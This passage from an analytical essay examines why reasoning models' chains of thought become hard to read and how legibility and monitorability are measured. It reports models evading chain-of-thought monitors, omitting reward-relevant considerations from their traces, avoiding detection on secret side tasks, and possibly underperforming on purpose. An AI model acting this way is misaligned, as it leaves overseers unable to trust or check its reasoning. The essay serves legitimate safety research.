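The re-run also has limits. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nostalgebraist had no official copy for comparison. The test also didn't include R1-Zero. DeepSeek's developers ran that model themselves and complained about its readability, so another company's mistakes can't explain their complaint.

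### Models as judges of readability

A second set of ratings suggests that a properly working copy of R1 is easy to read. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces from five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. The scale runs from 0 for gibberish to 4 for a trace that the user could follow easily. R1 averaged 99.20% of the maximum. Qwen3 235B had the lowest average, at 97.33%, and no trace from any of the models scored below 2.

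The grading instructions treat a change of language as a loss of legibility, on the assumption that the reader of the trace also wrote the prompt. A trace that mixes languages should get a 2, and one entirely in another language a 0. The grader detected that R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. But even if every point R1 lost came from traces that scored 2, those traces would be only 1.6% of the total.

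Emmons and colleagues graded only traces that led to correct answers, because a very hard question can confuse a model and they wanted to know whether reasoning that works is also readable. But this filter removes much of the text that worries people. It would have excluded at least 42 of the 60 worst traces in Jozdien's data. A model could therefore get a high score even if it wrote gibberish whenever it answered incorrectly.

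They also tested the grader on text they had deliberately spoiled. They encoded traces, replaced words with nonsense, changed language every few words and imitated the strange style that earlier work had found in o3. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%. This shows that the grader can recognize severe damage, but it is little evidence that the grader would notice a single stray "vantage", or a familiar word such as "watchers" that has changed its meaning.

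A model's readability grades are also estimates of what would confuse a person, and they can be too high or too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, can follow Chinese, chemistry and many kinds of code that a human reader may not. In nostalgebraist's re-run, GPT-4o gave three traces a score of 5, and two of its explanations cited chemical notation or convoluted chemical names, which might not have troubled a chemist. Readers had also told Jozdien that the grader gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

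A second grader is a useful check only if it makes different errors from the first. Emmons and colleagues repeated their ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in case Gemini 2.5 Pro favored its own traces, and got similar results. But both graders are Gemini models, so they could share a preference for Gemini's style. *CLORE* averages the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to reduce this kind of bias. All three could still miss the same problem, such as a passage that is clear to any large model but not to a person.

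The two sets of instructions also define the problem differently. If an English trace contains a useful step in Chinese, Emmons and colleagues' grader should mark it down, but the judges in *CLORE* should not, because they are told to count text as illegible only if it contributes nothing to the solution. A fluent English digression would lose no points with Emmons and colleagues' grader but would count as irrelevant content in *CLORE*. The *CLORE* definition is also hard to apply, because reading a passage doesn't reveal whether it affected the answer.

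A score of this kind can't show how readable the text is to people unless it has been checked against human readers. Emmons and colleagues compared the grader's scores with their own, but only on variations of the reasoning for one chemistry problem. They also used those examples to revise the grader's instructions, so the resulting agreement isn't an independent test.

### Traces that help a weaker model

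Roytburg and colleagues avoid asking for an opinion. They take a trace that led a reasoning model to the right answer, show a weaker model the first few percent of it, and check whether the weaker model can now finish the problem. They repeat this with longer and longer portions. The score is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the portions:

$$\text{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X_T|}\sum_{x \in X_T}\mu_T(x)$$

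FOTU stands for first-order transfer utility. $T$ is the reasoning model, $X_T$ is the set of trace portions, and $\mu_T(x)$ is the weaker models' accuracy when given the first $x$ percent of a trace. If a weaker model always failed with less than half of the trace and always succeeded with more, the score would be about 0.5.

The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law school admission questions. The weaker readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows six of the reasoning models, with ranks out of 12.

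| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate models rank lowest for helping weaker ones. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 are also among the most accurate and rank first and third. Overall, accuracy has a modest correlation of −0.39 with the score. Trace length correlates more strongly with it, at 0.68, but the ranking stays fairly similar after the researchers adjust for length.

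R1's high rank is further evidence that its traces are normally intelligible, since random tokens would give little help to a model with 1 billion parameters. But the test covers only problems that all the reasoning models solved, so, like the filter for correct answers, it leaves out the hard questions on which odd text is most likely.

The score was also related to how well a weak model could check the traces for errors. On mathematics problems, traces from models with high scores led to fewer false alarms. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest that small models lack the scientific knowledge to verify such answers, however clear the trace is.

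This method measures whether a trace contains usable steps, not whether its wording is strange. A weaker model might find the calculation it needs in a trace with 20 pointless uses of "wait", yet fail with one in perfect English that skips a step. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, came second to last in this ranking, even though the grader used by Emmons and colleagues gave its traces 99.71% for legibility.

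### Foreign scripts in OpenAI's 2026 models

Counting characters from other scripts requires no judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes such a count for the coding model, which was released in February. Apollo Research examined a near-final version and found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a model called GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha. At these rates, a 10,000-token trace would contain about 55 such tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and fewer than two for either of the others.

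According to Apollo, the foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, so a reader who knew the language could follow the sentence. They also appeared more often when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The 0.55% average could therefore come from occasional foreign words in most traces, or from a few traces with loops full of them. The share of traces with at least one foreign word would help distinguish these cases.

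In the Chinese and English count, all the models trained with rewards for correct answers had shares of Chinese tokens that rounded to 0.00% on English problems, far below 0.55%. But those were school and competition mathematics problems, while Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage. GPT-5.3-Codex might mix languages less on a mathematics test, or R1 might mix them more in Apollo's scenarios. The increase over GPT-5 is better evidence of a change, because both figures come from Apollo.

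A script count also misses some oddities and may include harmless text. It would miss French words and "marinade" because they are in Latin script, but it might count a Greek letter in a formula. Outsiders also can't attribute the increase to outcome-only training without knowing what OpenAI rewarded when it trained GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model was less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and better at controlling what it wrote there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths", so shorter outputs can't be the whole explanation.

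A script count or a legibility grade might miss this, because a trace can be in flawless English and still leave out information a monitor needs. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text. Most of its evidence that the model can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was instructed to do so, and the company is still investigating what the decline means for more capable models.

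## What close reading suggests about where the odd text comes from

Foreign-character counts and readability grades can show how much odd text a model writes, but not where the habit came from. Small details sometimes reveal more about its origin, because a misspelling or a wasteful abbreviation may fit one explanation and conflict with another.

### Shorthand in DeepSeek-V3.2

In 2026, 1a3orn read hundreds of reasoning traces from open models to see whether the models were developing their own language. The published examples come from DeepSeek-V3.2 solving puzzles about the order of several events named after animals. A program can generate these puzzles endlessly, so the model had almost certainly never seen the ones it solved. But the puzzles require a narrow kind of reasoning, and other tasks might produce other habits.

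The model begins in mostly complete sentences, but drops verbs and spaces as the trace gets longer. 1a3orn checked this impression with two crude measures. Forms of "to be", such as "is" and "are", became rarer as the trace went on, and punctuation with no space after it became more common.

1a3orn found that this model's abbreviations often use no fewer tokens than ordinary English. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while the model's "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Ct" and "Bd" use as many tokens as "Cat" and "Bird". One passage full of abbreviations came to 92 tokens, and the same passage in full words came to 89. The clipped style looks like compression because DeepSeek trained the model with a length penalty, but a code that developed under such a penalty should use fewer tokens than ordinary English.

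Common words usually have their own token, while the tokenizer often splits unfamiliar strings into several. Writing "Dg" therefore saves a letter for a person taking notes but adds a token for the model. The model probably abbreviates this way because it learned from text that people wrote.

A difference of three tokens in one passage is slight evidence, and other parts of the style do save tokens, as when "the linter is complaining" becomes "linter complaining". The length penalty may have favored note-like writing as a whole, with the style itself coming from human notes. Because GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, abbreviations that use a few extra tokens could spread if they appear in outputs that save more by dropping verbs.

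The model also drops occasional Chinese words into English traces, even though DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. Most of them make sense in context, such as 至少 ("at least"). A few make no sense but sound exactly like a phrase that would. In one trace the model writes 也不知到 where 也不知道 ("also don't know") would make sense. Both 到 and 道 are pronounced *dào*. People usually type Chinese by spelling the sound in Latin letters, using a system called pinyin, and then choosing the character, so it is easy to choose the wrong one.

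The wrong character most likely comes from text that someone typed in a hurry. A language model chooses its tokens directly and doesn't type characters by their sound. The wrong character is also no shorter or clearer than the right one, so using it wouldn't make a new code more efficient.

The typo doesn't prove that the text was someone's working notes, since people make the same mistake in many kinds of informal Chinese. It also doesn't explain why the model switched to Chinese at that point. Reinforcement learning could still have made an inherited phrase more common because the phrase was useful.

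1a3orn also argues more generally against the idea that the odd text is a new language. People working on hard problems often invent notation, as they did for calculus, but they don't invent whole languages. English can also be much denser than it is in a typical trace, as a good George Orwell essay shows. One reader objected that people have to make a separate effort to invent a language, whereas training changes how a model uses words as a side effect of everything else it learns. Biddulph, who proposed the vestigial-reasoning argument, agreed that apparent shorthand may reflect human habits, but he didn't think this could explain o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which looks nothing like a person's notes.

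### Rival explanations and their predictions

The 2025 typology by 1a3orn offers six explanations for this stranger kind of text and suggests what we would observe if each were true. The explanations can overlap.

| Explanation | Effect of removing or penalizing the odd text | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Accuracy falls a great deal | Word frequencies follow the pattern of human languages |
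| By-products with no function | Little or no loss | The odd words have unusually little influence on other tokens |
| Natural drift | A penalty on the odd text costs nothing | |
| Deliberate concealment | | More odd text when people are likely to check for misbehavior, and less in models trained only on mathematics |
| Context refresh, in which filler helps the model drop a failing approach | Some loss | The text comes in large blocks, and models with tools write less of it |
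| Conflicting habits that unfamiliar questions trigger together | | It appears on unusual questions and doesn't grow much during training |

The idea that the odd text is a more efficient language was popular early on. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that reinforcement learning is working properly once models stop speaking English in their chains of thought. The article, by Nathan Lambert, describes o3's odd language as over-optimization, in which training improved the results it rewarded but made the model worse at explaining itself. That description fits a by-product or drift better than a superior language. Lambert is confident that more complex training could fix the problem, but expects companies rushing to release models to put it off.

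The prediction about word frequencies refers to the Zipf-Mandelbrot law. If $r$ is a word's rank, with 1 for the most common word, its frequency is roughly

$$f(r) = \frac{C}{(r+b)^a}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $C$ are constants for the text. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the second most common word appears half as often as the first, and the tenth a tenth as often. A set of odd words that didn't follow this pattern would probably not be a working language. Matching it would prove little, because even random typing can produce something similar.

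An experiment by nostalgebraist is more direct evidence against the idea that the odd text is a language. They gave o3 a string of eight of its own pet words and asked it to think about them until it worked out what they meant. o3 tried initials, word lengths, synonyms and ciphers. It then got stuck in a loop, writing the same 14-word phrase 14 times, before adding "(lol)" and returning to ciphers. It later fell into several similar loops, but its output never mentioned that it was producing the same words it was trying to decode.

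Schoen doubts that o3's reaction to these words in a request is informative. But o3 also wrote them in its own trace, next to its attempts to interpret the phrase, and they don't seem to have had a meaning that it could state. They could still have had some effect, because a model can use words without being able to explain them, as people do with grammar rules.

Text can also be useful without meaning anything. Anthropic believes that its recent Claude models benefit slightly from filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, because each extra token lets the network do more computation. The benefit is limited because this computation can't build one step on another as ordinary reasoning does. Jozdien similarly suggests that training reinforced odd words by accident and the model then came to rely on them a little, in which case removing them would slightly reduce accuracy.

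One vivid example supports context refresh. In a test of whether it would deliberately underperform, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" many times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then addressed the question. If traces with such outbursts lead to correct answers more often than traces that stay stuck, training will reinforce the outbursts. A single trace can't establish that they improve accuracy, and o3 might have recovered despite the repetition.

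The evidence for drift depends on how much performance a model loses when training penalizes odd text. DeepSeek's model performed slightly worse when it was rewarded for consistent language, so 1a3orn concludes that drift is probably not the whole explanation. This is a weak argument against drift, because changing an arbitrary convention can hurt performance once the model depends on it.

Of the proposed explanations, concealment fits the evidence worst. In o3's traces, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent as in ordinary text on routine science questions, and 6,943 times as frequent in tests of alignment. If o3 used the word to hide its intentions, the word should have been more frequent in the alignment tests. 1a3orn also saw no way for training to teach concealment as long as developers don't reward or penalize what the trace contains, and thought that most developers were avoiding both.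 Anthropic has since disclosed that some of its reward code had access to the traces.

### Does meaning drift by default?

The 2026 dispute is mainly between Schoen on one side and nostalgebraist and 1a3orn on the other. Schoen holds that outcome-only training produces semantic drift unless developers act against it. He doesn't claim that models invent an alien language or inevitably fall into loops. He compares o3's traces before safety training to the notes he writes on his phone, in a shorthand that has changed over time and that probably nobody else could read. 1a3orn, by contrast, says DeepSeek-V3.2's shorthand comes from other people's notes.

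Schoen's best evidence is the drift of words such as "watchers" across o3's checkpoints before safety training. He also cites R1-Zero's poor readability and the gibberish that training reinforced in Meta's CWM. If meanings drift, a monitor could misread a trace even when the model isn't hiding anything.

nostalgebraist thinks that reinforcement learning puts little pressure on readability in either direction, so the result depends on the model's starting data and on details of the training. 1a3orn broadly agrees, and adds that developers probably repeat a cycle in which the traces of one model help to train the next. Each new model would then inherit its predecessor's style, whether readable or not.

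nostalgebraist's best evidence is that o3 looks like an outlier. They have read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other model families, and found none nearly as strange as o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. On one chemistry question, R1 wrote fluent English about whether the compound's name made sense, while o3 wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted". If o3's style were the default, nostalgebraist would expect another developer who used a simple recipe and didn't care about readability to have produced it too. R1-Zero came from such a recipe, and nostalgebraist recalls its traces as much more readable than o3's.

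Not everyone shares this one person's reading. Jozdien says that Grok 4 also writes strange traces. Reading for fluency could also miss the kind of drift that concerns Schoen. 1a3orn wouldn't be surprised if models gave ordinary words slightly more specialized meanings, but says that bored nine-year-olds can invent more new language than that in five minutes. Schoen replies that the changes in o3 went well beyond slightly specialized meanings.

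The two sides also disagree about how many independent cases there are. GPT-5 and some later OpenAI models share o3's pet words, but 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained them partly on o3's traces. If so, they are not independent evidence. A reader asked why OpenAI wouldn't have filtered out the odd traces first. 1a3orn guessed that it filtered only lightly, but nobody outside the company knows.

1a3orn first suggested that the published examples might be one-in-a-thousand oddities that researchers had picked for their strangeness, but later accepted that the odd words are very common. In earlier work that Schoen led, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in o3's traces on graduate-level science questions as in web text. 1a3orn still maintained that the passages people quote are a selection.

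nostalgebraist's most serious charge is that no readable model could count against Schoen's view. If a model's traces are unreadable, Schoen can say that this happens by default. If they are readable, he can say that the developer must have done something to make them so. nostalgebraist complains that he used R1 in both ways, first as an example of unreadable reasoning and then, when others found it readable, as a model that DeepSeek had cleaned up.

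Schoen answers that the charge conflates R1-Zero, which DeepSeek did not clean up, with R1, which it cleaned up only partly. This is a good answer for DeepSeek, whose developers described how they trained both models, but the charge is stronger against a company that keeps its training secret. Schoen says Gemini and Grok shouldn't count as evidence either way, since outsiders don't know what Google and xAI did to their reasoning traces. That seems right, but it also means the long list of readable models is weaker evidence against his view than it looks.

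He also makes the same charge against his opponents. If readability depends on unspecified training details, they can blame every unreadable model on a bug or a badly chosen starting point. He asks how anyone holding that view could have predicted the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning. nostalgebraist replies that OpenAI's models have long had odd verbal habits, in their answers as well as their reasoning, so another one was no surprise. nostalgebraist admits that this explanation came after the fact.

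Schoen thinks OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning on o3's reasoning traces made the repetition worse. nostalgebraist concludes that nobody should assume training on traces makes them more readable. Schoen objects that imitating examples differs greatly from reinforcement learning with a grader that prefers polite, harmless text. The objection is reasonable, but someone still has to show which kind of training a particular model had and what effect it had.

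Both views would be easier to test if their supporters said what would change their minds. Schoen's view would be weaker if a long outcome-only training run, with no filtering or rewards for readability, left the meanings of words unchanged. His opponents' view would be weaker if many different starting models drifted to a similar degree. Sullivan and Koller's small experiments support part of each position, because reinforcement learning made the traces of Llama and Gemma, but not Qwen, harder for other models to follow. Both sides eventually found the exchange unproductive and gave it up.

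### Claude and the traces that reached the reward

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is a disputed case because its reasoning traces tend to be in clear, friendly English. If Anthropic had not shaped the traces during training, they would be good evidence that reasoning stays readable without intervention.

In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning traces in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the traces went to preference models, which score the quality of responses. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the exposure had significantly changed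 Mythos Preview's reasoning.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, Alex Mallen of the safety organization Redwood Research lists a separate error that exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces to the training process, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

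Anthropic revised its estimates in August. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the new figures for the share of training episodes with exposed traces: 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz treats these as lower bounds. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more.

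Exposure affects training only if the reward depends on what the trace contains. A reader of Mallen's post argued that it wouldn't on these tasks, because the reward would depend only on whether the model completed them. Another replied that a preference model could easily mark down a stated plan to cheat, even if it was mainly meant to judge the result. Either could be right for a particular task. Mallen suggests testing this by changing only the trace and seeing whether the reward changes.

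The policy-gradient formula gives a rough idea of how much a small leak could matter. In the earlier worked example, a 10-point advantage in success rate took a tic from 25% of outputs to 95% in 400 steps. If readable English had the same advantage in exposed episodes and none in the rest, the same rise would take about 7,800 steps at 5.1% exposure, which is shorter than R1-Zero's run, and 200,000 steps at 0.2%. The step size is only illustrative, and a leak near the end of training could have more influence on the finished model. Still, a leak as small as Opus 4.6's is unlikely to explain why its traces are readable.

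Ryan Greenblatt, in the same post, also thinks the accidents are not the main influence. In his view, Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers and sometimes reasons in the answer itself. Rewards for well-written, harmless answers could then shape the trace too, even when no grader sees it. He believes this mostly affects how readily a model writes its thoughts down when it doesn't need to.

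Odd text may also be inherited from earlier models. Anthropic says that early in Mythos Preview's training it used supervised learning on transcripts from its predecessors. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of this fine-tuning data with tools that had access to the reasoning traces. A preference that entered Claude's reasoning several generations ago could therefore have persisted without any new reward.

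nostalgebraist and Schoen interpret this history differently. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it stopped deliberately supervising traces with Claude 4.5, and later models are no less readable. nostalgebraist takes this to show that a readable starting point can keep reinforcement learning on a readable path. Schoen replies that between the accidents, the influence of rewarded answers and the inherited traces, there has never been a Claude model whose reasoning was free from such pressure. Both can be right, because the readable starting point may itself be the product of earlier pressure. Claude's readability is then compatible with Schoen's claim about what happens by default and with nostalgebraist's claim about the importance of starting data.

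There is good evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't use a private code, at least in mathematics. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, the model solved problems just as well. Its performance should have dropped if the exact wording carried hidden information. In the system card, Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as "generally both legible and predictive of its actions", but warns that the exposure may have influenced it.

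A readable trace can also leave things out. In a few training episodes, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's internal activity indicated it was considering how a grader would score its work, but the trace didn't mention this. In tests with a secret side task, the model's rate of avoiding detection while writing long traces rose from about zero to 3.8%. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic now believes the exposure substantially damaged people's ability to monitor this model through its reasoning.

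This makes it hard to learn anything about outcome-only training by comparing Claude with o3. The two differ in their starting data, in how their developers trained them for safety and in how much of their reasoning was available to the reward function. A fairer test would be to train two copies of one base model that had never seen Claude's traces, and make the reasoning available to the reward function in only one of the runs.
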